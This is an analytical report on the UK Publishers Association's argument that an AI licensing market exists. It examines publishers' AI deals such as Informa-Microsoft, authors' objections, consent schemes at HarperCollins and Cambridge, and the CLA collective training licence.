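# The UK Publishers Association's licensing-market argument and publishers' AI licensing deals

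## The Publishers Association's case that a licensing market exists

The Publishers Association (PA) is the trade body for book and journal publishers in the United Kingdom. Its members range from university presses and large journal houses to publishers of novels and children's books. It lobbies for them but doesn't sell licences itself. In the dispute over artificial intelligence and copyright, the PA has mainly opposed a copyright exception that would let AI developers copy published works without permission or payment. Its main argument is that AI companies already pay publishers for text, so a market exists and the government has no good reason to override it. How widely that argument applies depends mostly on which works the market covers and who gets the money.

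### Why training involves copying, and what UK law allows

To train a language model, a developer collects a very large amount of text, breaks it into short units and has the model repeatedly predict missing or following words, adjusting the model's internal numbers as it goes. Learning from a book does not infringe copyright, because copyright does not protect facts or ideas. The legal problem is the copying involved. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that someone copies the works to assemble a dataset, the developer copies them again to download it, and cleaning and reformatting the text can produce further copies. Under section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, each copy made in the UK needs a licence unless an exception applies.

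The same applies to two later stages, both of which usually involve copying. In fine-tuning, a developer adapts an existing model with a smaller, specialised set of texts. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model looks up documents when a user asks a question and uses them in its answer.

Section 29A of the Act contains the one exception in UK law aimed at this kind of work. It covers text and data mining (TDM), the computer analysis of large bodies of text or data, but only for non-commercial research. A university scientist can mine journal articles that she already has lawful access to, but a drug company running the same analysis needs permission. Drug companies do run such analyses, and the law firm Linklaters gives the mining of patents and academic articles for drug discovery as its example of TDM in *UK Government announces new copyright exception for commercial text and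 data mining*. Some AI developers also cite an exception for temporary copies, though its conditions are narrow.

The title of the Linklaters note refers to an earlier round of the same fight. In 2022 the government announced that it would extend the TDM exception to commercial use. The PA and other publishing bodies objected in a joint letter to the business secretary, which the Publishers Association's *The Publishers Content Forum raise concerns over new copyright exception* describes, that any entity anywhere would be able to mine their works for free. That exception never became law. The government tried again with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and set out four options:

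- Option 0: leave the law as it is.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright, so that developers need a licence in all cases.
- Option 2: create a broad TDM exception, covering commercial use, with no opt-out for rightsholders.
- Option 3: create a TDM exception for any purpose that applies unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the work, along with rules on transparency.

Ministers preferred option 3, but only 3% of roughly 10,100 online respondents chose it, while 88% chose option 1, according to MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025). These percentages reflect mobilisation as much as opinion, since many people sent in template answers circulated by interested organisations. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for option 3 and did not name a new preferred option.

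### The argument

The PA argues that developers already buy licences to published text, so they can get access to it and there is no market failure for an exception to correct. The publisher Penguin contributed to the PA's consultation response and endorsed it. Penguin's *Response to consultation copyright and AI* says that the law is clear and that the developing market in AI licences "shows there is no market failure" that would require an exception.

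In a statement carried in the International Publishers Association's *Copyright update UK government statement on copyright and AI*, Dan Conway, the PA's chief executive, warned that other forms of exception, including ones limited to science and research, could do even more damage than the one the government had just abandoned. He also called them unjustifiable given a growing licensing market. Even if that market makes an exception unnecessary, an exception could still be harmless, for instance if the developers who now pay would go on paying. To show harm, the PA needs evidence of what buyers would do after a change in the law, which a list of existing deals doesn't provide.

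The first of the three steps is basically true, since developers do buy licences. The second is shakier. Market failure concerns the sales that don't happen, so pointing to sales that did happen can't rule it out. In the impact assessment accompanying the UK Government's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials identified several failures in this market. Anyone can copy openly available web text without paying. Rightsholders often can't tell whether a developer has used their work. There is no agreed standard for finding out who owns a text and on what terms they would license it. A few large developers may have most of the bargaining power. Officials also observed that most reported deals are between large rightsholders and large developers. Deals for one publisher's journals therefore don't show that another publisher can license its poetry.

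But these failures don't do much to justify an exception either. Most of them leave rightsholders unpaid, and letting developers copy for free would not help a publisher find out who had copied its books. The PA could concede that the market fails in places and argue that the remedy is to make developers disclose what they train on. It already asks for this, alongside its demand that ministers rule out an exception. This argument would be stronger than the version Penguin endorsed because it wouldn't depend on the market working well everywhere.

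The third step also has a gap. UK law contains exceptions for quotation, news reporting, education and libraries, and the UK Government describes such exceptions as serving wider public policy goals as well as fixing problems in markets. AI developers also base their case largely on investment and competition with other countries. The availability of licences does not answer these arguments, though it weakens any claim that developers cannot get the text at all.

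### What "Content Superpower" adds

In January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Association of Learned and Professional Society Publishers (ALPSP) told the government that a functional licensing market for text and data mining (TDM) and AI already existed. ALPSP (2022) said its members had sold TDM licences for many years and that the revenue was growing. Publishers lacked a survey of the market as a whole.

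The PA published *Content Superpower: UK publishing and the AI licensing market* in early March 2026, about two weeks before the government was due to report to Parliament. The PA describes it as the first comprehensive account of how book and journal publishers license content for AI. It is also a campaign document, and the PA launched it by calling on ministers to rule out any copyright exception.

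According to the report, publishers have licensed content for text and data mining for about a decade, and deals for AI training had followed by 2023. UKSG, a membership body for librarians and academic publishers, describes licensing for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as now "a meaningful and growing part of the market" in *Content Superpower* (2026), its notice of the report. RAG probably matters more to publishers than its late arrival suggests, because they can sell access repeatedly. A developer can train on an article once, but a RAG service needs the text whenever a user asks about it, and needs new articles as they are published.

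The other headline findings are forecasts. The PA expected the number of publishers active in the market to almost double during 2026, and all the major academic publishers in the UK to be active by the end of the year. Research Information's *Publishers call for AI transparency and copyright protection* reported the academic forecast as "100%". These forecasts deserve some weight because publishers are in a good position to know what they are negotiating. However, they are statements of intent from an interested party, and the deals could fall through.

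These figures also give little indication of the market's size. The UKSG summary describes the number of active publishers as having "almost double[d]" but omits the starting number, so the rise could have been from six to eleven or from sixty to 110. A publisher presumably counts as active whether it has sold one small licence or licensed its whole catalogue.

The PA's boldest claim is that the market is worth "many multiples of public estimates", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers the emerging trends* (2026). The law firm also reports that publishers are signing multi-million-pound deals, mostly with American technology firms. The PA's claim is plausible because companies rarely publish the terms of these contracts, and many never announce the contracts at all, so any estimate from public sources will be too low. The same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking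 the claim. The multiple also depends on what is counted. Public estimates tend to start from announced deals with AI companies. The PA's idea of an AI licensing market includes a decade of TDM licences, and adding those would raise the total even if every AI deal had been reported.

This difference in definition explains much of the apparent disagreement between the PA and the government. The PA calls the market "established", while the UK Government places it in "the early stages of development". The PA is right about the sale of rights to mine journals to research companies. The government's description better fits the sale of books and articles to companies that build general-purpose models, which was about three years old when both documents came out.

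The PA also argues that uncertainty about the law is holding the market back. The Society of Authors similarly told the consultation that the proposals themselves were hurting the current market. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright House of Lords Committee sets out licensing first approach*, a House of Lords committee gave a similar warning, but its concern was with "the development of a functioning licensing market", which suggests that the market is not yet fully developed.

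Later figures don't show whether the PA's forecasts for 2026 came true. The nearest thing to an update is *AI licensing strategy for UK publishers* (Woods, 2026), a study for the magazine publishers' trade body, the PPA. It drew on a tracker of 73 publicly known AI licensing agreements as of May 2026. This figure can't be compared with the PA's count of active publishers because it counts agreements and covers a different branch of publishing.

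### The £335 million figure

The PA has put UK academic publishers' 2021 revenue from commercial TDM, the older part of the market, at £335 million. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Publishing Sales Rose 5% in 2021* gives the PA's figure for total UK publishing sales that year as £6.7 billion. By these figures, commercial TDM would have been worth about a twentieth of the whole industry's sales, including consumer books.

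Very little of the £335 million can have come from the kind of AI training deal now in dispute, because the figure is for 2021 and the PA's own chronology has such deals arriving by 2023. The government suggests the sum may reflect many small purchases by commercial research organisations, separate from the deals with AI developers. A typical buyer would be a drug company that mines the literature on a protein.

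A rough comparison also suggests that the £335 million measures something other than revenue from AI training datasets. The UK Government cites an estimate of £2.2 billion for that revenue worldwide in 2024. If the £335 million were the same sort of revenue, British academic publishers alone would have earned about 15% of that amount three years earlier, before the boom in demand, which is unlikely.

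The TDM figure also depends on how fees are attributed. When a company buys a journal subscription that includes mining rights, someone has to decide what share of the fee is for the mining. A generous rule would produce a larger figure than a strict one for the same payments.

The figure still gives the PA some support. The exceptions proposed in 2022 and 2024 would both have covered commercial TDM in general, not just the training of chatbots. If research companies were paying anything like £335 million a year for mining rights, either proposal could have put that income at risk. The figure is therefore relevant to what publishers stood to lose, but it is poor evidence that AI developers are willing to pay for books.

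### Counting the announced deals

The best independent starting point on the AI deals is the work of CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow that studies the regulation of the creative economy. Using reports that CREATe had referenced, the UK Government counted approximately 14 major deals in 2024 in which the content provider's parent company was British. All of them were with four American AI companies. The total includes the *Financial Times*, which has its head office in London but doesn't strictly meet the criterion because its owner is Japanese.

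Fourteen deals with four buyers amount to a real but thin market. If one of the four decided it had enough text, or could get what it needed elsewhere, much of the demand would disappear.

A count like this leaves out every contract that the parties did not disclose, which is the PA's main complaint about public estimates. It also leaves out small TDM licences, and would miss much of the licensing through intermediaries and pay-per-crawl services that have begun to sell access to text. It counts a licence for one newspaper and a licence for thousands of journals as one deal each.

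The test of British parentage excludes the largest consumer book publishers in Britain. Penguin Random House belongs to a German group, Hachette to a French one and HarperCollins to an American one, so a deal by any of them would fall outside the fourteen.

Counting announced deals can also overstate the market, because the count may include deals that have since ended. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its video generator, Sora. According to Lewis Silkin, OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026, which in effect ended the arrangement.

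### Why academic deals say little about novels

The PA represents both academic publishers and trade publishers, who sell to the general reader, and it makes the same argument for both. Its evidence is much stronger for academic publishers. The £335 million is academic revenue, the prediction of full participation is about academic publishers, and the UKSG list of key findings has no equivalent for publishers of fiction or general non-fiction. There are several reasons to expect the two markets to differ.

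Many journal articles sit behind paywalls, so a developer that wants them lawfully has to deal with the publisher. Academic papers are also harder to replace than general books. A developer whose model answers medical questions needs the paper that reports a particular trial, while one teaching a model how English prose works can probably do without any given thriller if it has enough others. The UK Government expects rightsholders with specialist, hard-to-replace content to have more bargaining power, and academic publishers have a lot of such content.

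The buyers also differ. Research companies were paying to mine journals years before anyone wanted text to train chatbots, while nobody had a comparable reason to mine novels. Academic publishers could therefore extend a business they already had.

Academic authors commonly assign copyright to their publisher or grant it a very broad licence, which is how Taylor & Francis could license a large body of work to Microsoft in one contract. Trade authors usually keep their copyright and license only particular uses, so a trade publisher may have to ask their permission first. HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft reportedly paid authors $2,500 a book, and hundreds agreed. The deal shows that AI companies will sometimes pay for trade books, but also that licensing is much slower when each author has a say.

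Even academic publishers may be disappointed by what they earn from AI. In a January 2026 guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, Jonathan Woahn argued that AI would not be the windfall many in the industry were hoping for.

Some of the money now coming to trade publishers from AI companies is not licensing income. *Harry Potter publisher lands £14m in Anthropic AI payout* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Bloomsbury expects about £14 million from the $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case against Anthropic over pirated copies of books. The settlement puts a price on past copying and may well persuade other developers to buy licences, but it is not evidence that Anthropic was a willing buyer.

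In September 2026 *Publishers Weekly*, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026), counted at least 15 lawsuits by authors against AI companies and roughly 10 more by publishers. Some publishers were forming partnerships with the AI industry at the same time. Small British publishers are mostly waiting for a collective licence, which would cover many rightsholders at once, or turning to lawyers. In February 2026 almost 40 members of the Independent Publishers Guild sent letters of claim to several leading AI developers, alleging that they may have trained their models on books and journals without permission.

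## Deals made by publishers and the objections of their authors

The best-documented British deal, between Informa and Microsoft, also angered authors the most. Informa is a London-listed company that makes most of its money from trade shows. It owns Taylor & Francis, which publishes academic books and journals under its own name and imprints such as Routledge and CRC Press. Informa told investors in May 2024 that it had signed the agreement. Authors found out in July from social media and the trade press.

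### What Informa sold to Microsoft

Informa announced its agreement with Microsoft in a trading update, alongside a bigger share buyback and a new chief executive for Taylor & Francis. According to Informa, the agreement runs from 2024 to 2027 and is non-exclusive, so Informa can sell the same content to others. Microsoft gets access to "Advanced Learning content and data" to improve its AI systems. It pays an initial fee of more than $10 million, then a recurring payment in 2025, 2026 and 2027. Informa did not disclose the size of the recurring payments.

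Press reports often described this as a sale of research articles, but "Advanced Learning" probably means mainly books. Informa's results list it separately from journal subscriptions and open-access research, and the plans for it include audiobooks. *Academic publisher sells access to researchers’ articles to Microsoft AI* (2024), published in Omnibus, the newspaper of Aarhus University in Denmark, quotes a later written reply in which Taylor & Francis said its AI partners had access to "a range of archive content". Outsiders can't tell from this reply whether Microsoft received journal articles.

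The fee is also an imperfect guide to what the text is worth. Informa called it a data access fee, but under the same agreement the two companies are to develop citation tools and specialised AI agents for authors and librarians, and Informa's staff are to use Microsoft's Copilot software. Either side may have accepted a worse price on one part of the deal to get a better one on another.

The two protections Informa named for the licensed works were limits on verbatim extracts and "alignment on the importance of detailed citation references". It did not say how long an extract could be. The citation wording is even weaker, because two companies can agree that citation is important without either being obliged to cite. Todd Carpenter, who runs an American standards body for the information industry, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that the wording was an important first step, but he expected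 the contract to be vaguer about citation than about extracts. Software can easily detect a copied passage and cap its length, but it is much harder to get a model to state whose book a summary came from.

### Informa's AI revenue since 2024

In its half-year results in July 2024, Informa revealed a second AI partner, which it declined to name, and said it expected more than $75 million from AI partnerships that year. The Microsoft fee was a small part of this total, which The Bookseller converted to £58 million, about 9% of Taylor & Francis's 2023 revenue.

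Informa (2026) reported that its 2025 revenue from "non-recurring" data access contracts was below the "exceptional" level of 2024. It gave no total, but later figures allow a rough estimate for the first half of 2025. Informa (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had revenue of £308.5 million in the first half of 2026. On an underlying basis, this was 4.4% lower than a year earlier, or 5.4% higher excluding the one-off contracts. The gap between those two rates implies that the contracts brought in about £30 million in the first half of 2025.

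Informa signed no new contracts of this kind in the first half of 2026, but said that its content was still attracting interest and that it was exploring deals with AI companies and other businesses. Large one-off contracts arrive irregularly, so six months without one doesn't show that demand has disappeared. It does qualify the forecast in *Content Superpower* that the number of active publishers would almost double in 2026, because an active publisher can go six months without a new sale. Informa's use of the word "non-recurring" also suggests that it doesn't count on training deals for steady income. The yearly payments from Microsoft may be steadier, but Informa has not published them.

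### How a publisher can license a work without asking its author

Once an author has assigned the copyright in a journal article, the publisher owns it and can sell a licence without the author's consent. The University of Edinburgh Library explains the recent deals to its researchers in this way. Thomas Lancaster, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told Times Higher Education that many researchers do not realise how much they permit when they assign copyright.

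Books are more complicated because some authors assign copyright to the publisher, while others keep it and grant exclusive rights, in which case the publisher's right to license the book depends on what the grant covers. Informa maintains that even its early contracts let it publish, sell, distribute and license the content, including for AI training. Hammersley (2024), in *Publishers must not feed the machine munching through the academy*, doubts that this is true for books published before large language models existed, and thinks that probably only a court could decide.

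The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, argues that publishing contracts typically cover only the publication of all or part of the work. Many contracts extend to technologies "now or hereafter known", but the Guild reads that phrase as covering new ways of publishing, such as the e-book. Training a model is a different kind of use, because no reader receives the book.

This is a good argument against a clause about formats. It is weaker against a clause that lets the publisher license the work generally or make derivative works from it, and weaker still where the author assigned the whole copyright. In those cases the Guild relies largely on fairness, arguing that nobody should train AI on a writer's work without the writer's permission, whoever owns the copyright.

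The contract also determines how much an author is paid. Carpenter puts royalties on scholarly books at between 5% and 15%, though a contract may set a different rate for licences. Journal authors usually transfer their rights without payment, and many now pay a fee to publish open access. Taylor & Francis' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for academic research* promises that authors will receive royalties from AI partnerships according to their contracts. Book authors may therefore receive a small payment, but most journal authors will receive nothing because their contracts don't include royalties.

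### The objections and the publisher's replies

Ruth Alison Clemens, a lecturer in modern English literature at Leiden University, started the public dispute with a post on X on 17 July 2024. She wrote that Taylor & Francis had sold Microsoft access to Routledge's data, including her own publications. The Bookseller confirmed the story two days later.

Her first complaint was that Taylor & Francis had not told her about the deal. She told The Bookseller that she had heard about it "via word of mouth". Ambre Morvan of the Society of Authors, the British writers' union, said that publishers should not sign such deals without first consulting authors, and that the deals raised questions about data protection and moral rights, meaning an author's rights to be named and to object to mistreatment of the work. Hammersley noted that Informa had announced the agreement, somewhat cryptically, in a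 press release aimed at the markets. When The Bookseller asked Taylor & Francis whether it had told authors, a spokesman said he could not comment further. Omnibus also asked and got no direct answer. The publisher has given no sign that it wrote to authors beforehand, so the dispute is mostly about whether it should have done so.

Clemens said that any opt-out policy would now be useless, since authors had not known there was anything to opt out of. Taylor & Francis would not discuss the matter with The Bookseller, but it answered one of its own authors. Salmons (2024), in *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI*, published the replies to her questions about her three Routledge books. An editor told her that licensing was a fundamental part of a publisher's role and that the standard contracts gave authors no way to opt out of a particular use. When she pressed, the editorial director for social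 science books wrote that her work had already gone to both AI partners and that there was "now no possibility of withdrawing it".

The dispute about payment is partly a misunderstanding. Clemens wrote that she was not paid for the use of her research. Taylor & Francis replied that authors would receive royalties under their contracts, and Informa told investors that the partnerships would bring "additional royalties for authors". These statements can all be true if some book authors receive a royalty and article authors do not. Hammersley objected that it was unclear how the extra royalties would arise or who would gain. Informa has still not published the total it paid to authors or how it divided the money.

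Informa's accounts allow a guess at the upper limit on royalties. In the first half of 2026 its underlying operating profit grew by 2.4%, or by 6.9% excluding the previous year's one-off data contracts. On profit of £548.3 million, that implies the contracts contributed around £22 million of profit from roughly £30 million of revenue. All their costs, including royalties, would then have come to about a quarter of the revenue. This assumes that Informa recorded the royalties in the same period as the income, which it may not have done.

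The authors also objected that the deals would harm scholarship. Salmons expected models to break her work into fragments and return it garbled, perhaps with her name attached. Her books set out a taxonomy of collaboration, which makes little sense in pieces. Hammersley worried more that better models would make it harder to tell a student's essay from a machine's, and he asked why an academic publisher should speed that up. Peter Dalsgaard, a professor of information studies at Aarhus who has published with Taylor & Francis, told Omnibus that scholarship depends on tracing claims to their sources, which language models make very difficult. He also expected publishers to sell academics tools that their own unpaid work had helped to build.

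Taylor & Francis responds that models will be more accurate if they learn from reliable academic work than from whatever is on the open web. This addresses Salmons's worry better than it addresses the others. If the publisher is right about accuracy, Hammersley's problem with student essays gets worse. Dalsgaard's concern depends on the citation terms, which Informa has described more loosely than any other part of the agreement. As Carpenter points out, citations matter a good deal to academics because most of them earn little or nothing directly from publishing, while citations lead to jobs and promotion.

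### Publishers that asked first

In November 2024, HarperCollins, one of the five largest trade publishers in the United States, asked authors individually whether it could license selected nonfiction titles from its backlist for AI training. According to Publishers Weekly (2024), the licence lasts three years and pays $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. HarperCollins did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft. The Bookseller reported that HarperCollins UK authors also received the offer.

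HarperCollins's terms were more specific than any Informa has made public. According to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*, the AI system may output no more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text. The buyer also promised not to take text from pirate websites. The author's share is paid separately and does not count towards paying off an advance. The Guild praised HarperCollins mainly because it treated AI training as outside its existing contracts.

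Some authors objected even though HarperCollins asked for their consent. Daniel Kibblesmith, who was asked to license his picture book *Santa's Husband*, called the offer "abominable". Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said most of his authors were uneasy, partly because they didn't know who the buyer was. He also questioned the three-year limit, since nobody can untrain a model when the licence runs out. The Guild thought an equal split gave HarperCollins far too much. It argued that a publisher selling a right that belongs to the author should keep roughly an agent's commission, plus something for preparing the files.

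Cambridge University Press is a closer comparison with Taylor & Francis because it is also an academic publisher with similar contracts. Ben Denne, its director of academic book publishing, explained its policy in Authors Alliance's interview *AI Licensing* (2025). Cambridge had concluded, much as Informa had, that the clause on derivative uses in its existing contracts "technically" covered AI licensing. It decided to ask authors anyway, because nobody signing those contracts had known that this technology was coming.

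In May 2024 Cambridge began emailing authors a contract addendum to sign, and it did not count silence as consent. If a book has several contracted authors, all must agree, and Denne said that a sizeable number of books were stuck because only some of their authors had signed. For an edited volume, however, Cambridge asks only the editors and applies their answer to everyone who wrote a chapter. New contracts include an AI licensing clause by default, though Cambridge removes it on request.

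Authors who opt in get 20% of the net revenue. When a developer buys books to train a model, Cambridge divides the fee across the titles and pays the royalty on each title's share. For a retrieval service, it would divide the money according to how often the service retrieves each book. Denne expected most training licences to last two to five years, after which the developer would destroy the dataset but keep the models it had built. Gottlieb's objection therefore still applies under Cambridge's terms.

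Most of the authors who replied agreed. In *Generative AI*, its 2025 annual review, Cambridge University Press & Assessment reported that it had consulted more than 40,000 authors and signed a "significant" deal covering part of its list. It did not name the customer or the price. Seeking consent had taken time, though. Mandy Hill, its managing director, told The Bookseller in October 2024 that asking authors was a "huge extra investment" and would delay deals. Denne still had no deals to report in March 2025, by which time Informa had already had its best year for AI revenue.

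### What an author receives per title

The HarperCollins deal brings in $5,000 a title, of which the author gets $2,500. For Cambridge, only the author's share, 20%, is public. At that rate, a hypothetical $5 million licence covering 20,000 books would bring in $250 a book and pay the author $50.

The same calculation can't be done for Taylor & Francis, because Informa has not published the number of works it licensed or the share that went to authors. The year's $75 million would match HarperCollins's $5,000 a title if the licences covered only 15,000 books, but Taylor & Francis has more than 200,000. If the licences covered all of those books and nothing else, the revenue would be at most about $375 a title, and a 10% royalty on that would be under $40. These figures are illustrative, and a licence for a smaller selection would pay more per book.

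The comparison is somewhat unfair to academic publishers, because HarperCollins was selling a selection of titles, while a large academic list includes many books that sell only a few hundred copies. An AI developer might not pay much for any one of them, so even a generous share might earn the author little. Asking for consent also doesn't guarantee good pay. Cambridge gave its authors a choice, but in a big enough deal each might receive less than the price of an academic book.

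### Consequences for the PA's argument

The authors' objections don't undermine the PA's claim that developers buy licences. Microsoft did pay, and a publisher that owns the copyright can sell a licence even if the author objects. The deals are evidence of income for publishers, but they don't show on their own that authors agreed or gained. The same is true of the 14 deals that the government counted from CREATe's work. Cambridge argues that licensing matters because it protects authors' rights. That reasonably describes its own scheme, but it poorly describes the experience of Salmons, whose publisher told her she could neither opt out beforehand nor withdraw afterwards.

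Awkwardly for the PA, its evidence of a market is strongest in academic publishing, where authors have the least say and often receive no royalty. If a copyright exception replaced licensing, the publisher of a typical Taylor & Francis article would lose its fee, but the author would lose no veto and no direct income. The author might lose something indirectly, since Informa said it would put a third of its AI profit into technology, open research and new AI products, and a developer relying on an exception would have no contract limiting extracts or encouraging citation. A HarperCollins author would lose much more, including the right to refuse and $2,500 a book, but such deals are far rarer.

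## A collective licence for publishers and authors without direct deals

A small poetry press has little chance of getting a contract like Informa's with Microsoft. A developer's lawyers need about as long to negotiate a licence for 50 titles as for 50,000, so developers approach the big catalogues first and may never reach the small ones. Sajeeda Merali, chief executive of the PPA, the magazine publishers' body, said that many of her members "simply don't have the scale needed to influence the deal room" (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). Small developers have a similar problem. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* argues that only well-funded AI companies can afford to license work by work and firm by firm.

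Universities could not ask permission for every chapter their staff photocopied. Decades ago, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), a regulated not-for-profit body, began selling each university one licence covering many publishers and sharing out the fees. CLA now wants to do the same for AI developers with its Generative AI Training Licence. Its partners are two other not-for-profit bodies, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), which represents more than 4,500 publishers, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which has over 130,000 members.

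The PA is one of the four trade associations that own PLS, whose new product would help prove the PA's case.

### How the scheme works

A publisher starts by opting in through PLS. It chooses which works to include and which uses to allow, according to *AI and Publishing*, a note on the scheme by the law firm Wiggin. A medical publisher could, for instance, let developers use its journals for RAG but not to train models. Publishers that have never dealt with PLS can also join. Self-published authors can take part if they belong to ALCS, Holloway told members of the Alliance of Independent Authors in *News Summary*.

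The publisher then supplies the text for an online store that CLA has built. A photocopying licence needs no such store, because the customer already has the book and lacks only permission to copy it. AI developers want clean files as well as permission, and CLA is offering both. Reema Selhi of the visual artists' society DACS told a committee of the UK Parliament that the agreements image banks and publishers have been signing are "content deals rather than copyright licences".

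A developer that wants the text tells CLA what it plans to do, agrees a licence and a fee, and gets access to the store. CLA collects the money and passes it on to publishers through PLS and to authors through ALCS.

### What CLA has published about the terms

CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* describes the licence to possible customers but gives no price. CLA asks interested companies to fill in a form. Individual quotes make sense because buyers range from a start-up adapting a model for lawyers to a company training a general-purpose one. But a small publisher can't work out from public information what it would earn by opting in.

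CLA and its partners don't appear to have published how fees would be split between publishers and authors either, or how they would be divided among works. Both could matter as much as the price. If CLA divided a training fee equally by title, a pamphlet would earn as much as an encyclopedia, while dividing it by length would favour publishers of long books.

At the end of September 2026, ALCS was due to pay about £12.4 million to 31,569 members for uses such as photocopying, an average of £394 each. If AI developers paid £10 million a year for the new licence, half went to authors and administration cost nothing, the authors' half would average less than £40 per member across all ALCS members.

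CLA promises developers an indemnity against infringement claims by third parties. If someone sues a developer over text it licensed through the scheme, CLA will cover some or all of the cost, though it hasn't published the limits. The indemnity is valuable because many book contracts are unclear about AI. A publisher might opt in a novel when the AI rights still belong to the novelist, and the developer would have no way of knowing. The indemnity moves at least some of that risk to CLA, which gives CLA a reason to check who owns the rights. It doesn't cover claims over books outside the scheme.

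The licence's treatment of past training is less clear. In its principles for generative AI, CLA (2024) wanted developers to compensate rightsholders for earlier unauthorised use as well as pay for future use. Its page for customers lists "teams working retrospectively with large volumes of published content", which may mean companies that already hold text they never licensed. CLA doesn't explain whether the licence would release such a company from old claims. The Independent Publishers Guild is another of PLS's owners, and some of its members sent letters of claim to AI developers in February 2026. Those members would presumably want to know whether the licence affects their claims before opting in.

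### CLA's other licences for AI

CLA sells or plans several AI-related products, and demand for one can easily be mistaken for demand for another. Since 1 May 2025, its ordinary business licence has let employees copy works from participating publishers into the prompt of an AI tool. A consultant could paste in a trade magazine article and ask for a summary. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* explains that the tool must not use the prompt to train or fine-tune its model. The consultant's employer pays for this licence, not the company that built the model.

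In July 2024 CLA also agreed a TDM licence with its member organisations. That licence belongs to the older part of the market.

In 2025 CLA told Parliament that it would add a premium version of the workplace licence that included RAG, but it also offers RAG under the training licence, including to organisations building internal tools. A company setting up a search assistant for its own staff might therefore be unsure which licence it needs.

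In July 2026 PLS asked publishers about extending the workplace permissions further, to the licences for schools and universities, again with training excluded, according to ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026). It also asked whether publishers should take part by default, whereas each publisher has to opt in to the training licence. PLS evidently expects publishers to be less concerned about students using their work in prompts than about developers using it to train models.

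### From the announcement to late 2026

CLA, PLS and ALCS announced the training licence in April 2025, and CLA planned to make it available to developers in the third quarter of that year. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) included the claim that the new licence "shows that a copyright exception is neither necessary nor desirable", although the partners had not yet written its terms.

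PLS opened a consultation with publishers in June and, according to the PPA, kept it open until 22 August, less than six weeks before the quarter ended. The licence was not ready in time. Late in 2025 ALCS told its members that work was continuing, and after the government released the results of its copyright consultation, CLA spoke of launching the licence in 2026.

In March 2026, during the week of the London Book Fair, PLS began inviting publishers to opt in. CLA had built the store by then but had only begun "early discussions" with AI companies. Tom West, PLS's chief executive, said in a statement carried by the PPA that the first stage was about "engagement and collaboration". Wiggin described a further stage in which PLS, CLA and the developers would put the licensing framework into practice.

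On its undated page for customers, CLA nevertheless announces "the launch of the world's first voluntary collective licence for generative AI training". The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people in the industry use "launch" both for opening a scheme to publishers and for selling it to developers. The scheme had certainly opened to publishers by March 2026. Developers can ask CLA for terms, so in that sense the licence is also on offer to them.

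By the start of July 2026 more than 250 publishers had opted in, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*, which cited The Bookseller. That is a respectable start for under four months, but only about one in eighteen of the publishers PLS represents. The number of publishers also doesn't show how many works are in the store, since ten specialist journal publishers could easily supply more text than the other 240 combined.

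Neither CLA nor PLS appears to have named a buyer by early December 2026, and most likely there isn't one yet. AI companies often insist on secrecy, so an unannounced sale is possible. But both organisations want to show ministers that collective licensing works, and a first customer would be their best evidence. In its conference notes, *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*, PLS still called collective licensing "a possible route" and wrote about what it "could" do for publishers. In October, Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee covering culture and media, asked the minister how the government was supporting the "emerging collective licensing market" (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

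In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of a different scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers when AI search uses their content (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). So at least one large company will buy text collectively. But Yahoo bought it for search, which constantly needs fresh articles, so the deal is weak evidence that anyone will buy a collective licence to train a model on old books.

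### What authors want

ALCS surveyed its members in 2024 and received 13,574 responses. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that about 81% of respondents would welcome a collective licence. If their work was to be used in training, 91% wanted to give permission first, 96% wanted fair payment and 87% wanted credit. About 77% didn't know whether a developer had already used their work.

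The sample is large but not neutral, because everyone in it had already joined a society that collects money through collective licences, and only around a tenth of the members replied. Writers who distrust collecting societies, or who have never heard of ALCS, weren't asked. The survey also came before any terms were available, so authors who welcomed the idea of a collective licence might still reject one that paid, say, £40 a year.

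The 91% figure is a problem for the scheme as it stands, because the publisher decides whether to opt in a published book. ALCS represents authors in the negotiations, but that is different from asking each book's author, as Cambridge University Press did. The partners don't appear to have explained publicly what happens when a publisher wants to include a title and its author doesn't. If the author has no veto, a Taylor & Francis author who objected to the Microsoft deal would have much the same objection to this scheme, though ALCS would be collecting a payment for her.

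### Authors who belong to no society

ALCS also can't easily consult writers who aren't its members, yet their work may appear in books and magazines that publishers opt in to the licence. An anthology with 30 contributors might include ten whom ALCS has never contacted. In its late 2025 update, which Wiggin's *AI and Copyright Licensing* summarises, ALCS worried that an incomplete licence could "add weight to arguments made by the AI companies" that licensing is too difficult.

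ALCS was therefore considering asking the government for permission to run an extended collective licence, which lets a society license works by people who never joined it, unless they opt out. ALCS would first have to poll its members, publicise the works it meant to cover and set up a clear way to opt out. It had not decided when to apply.

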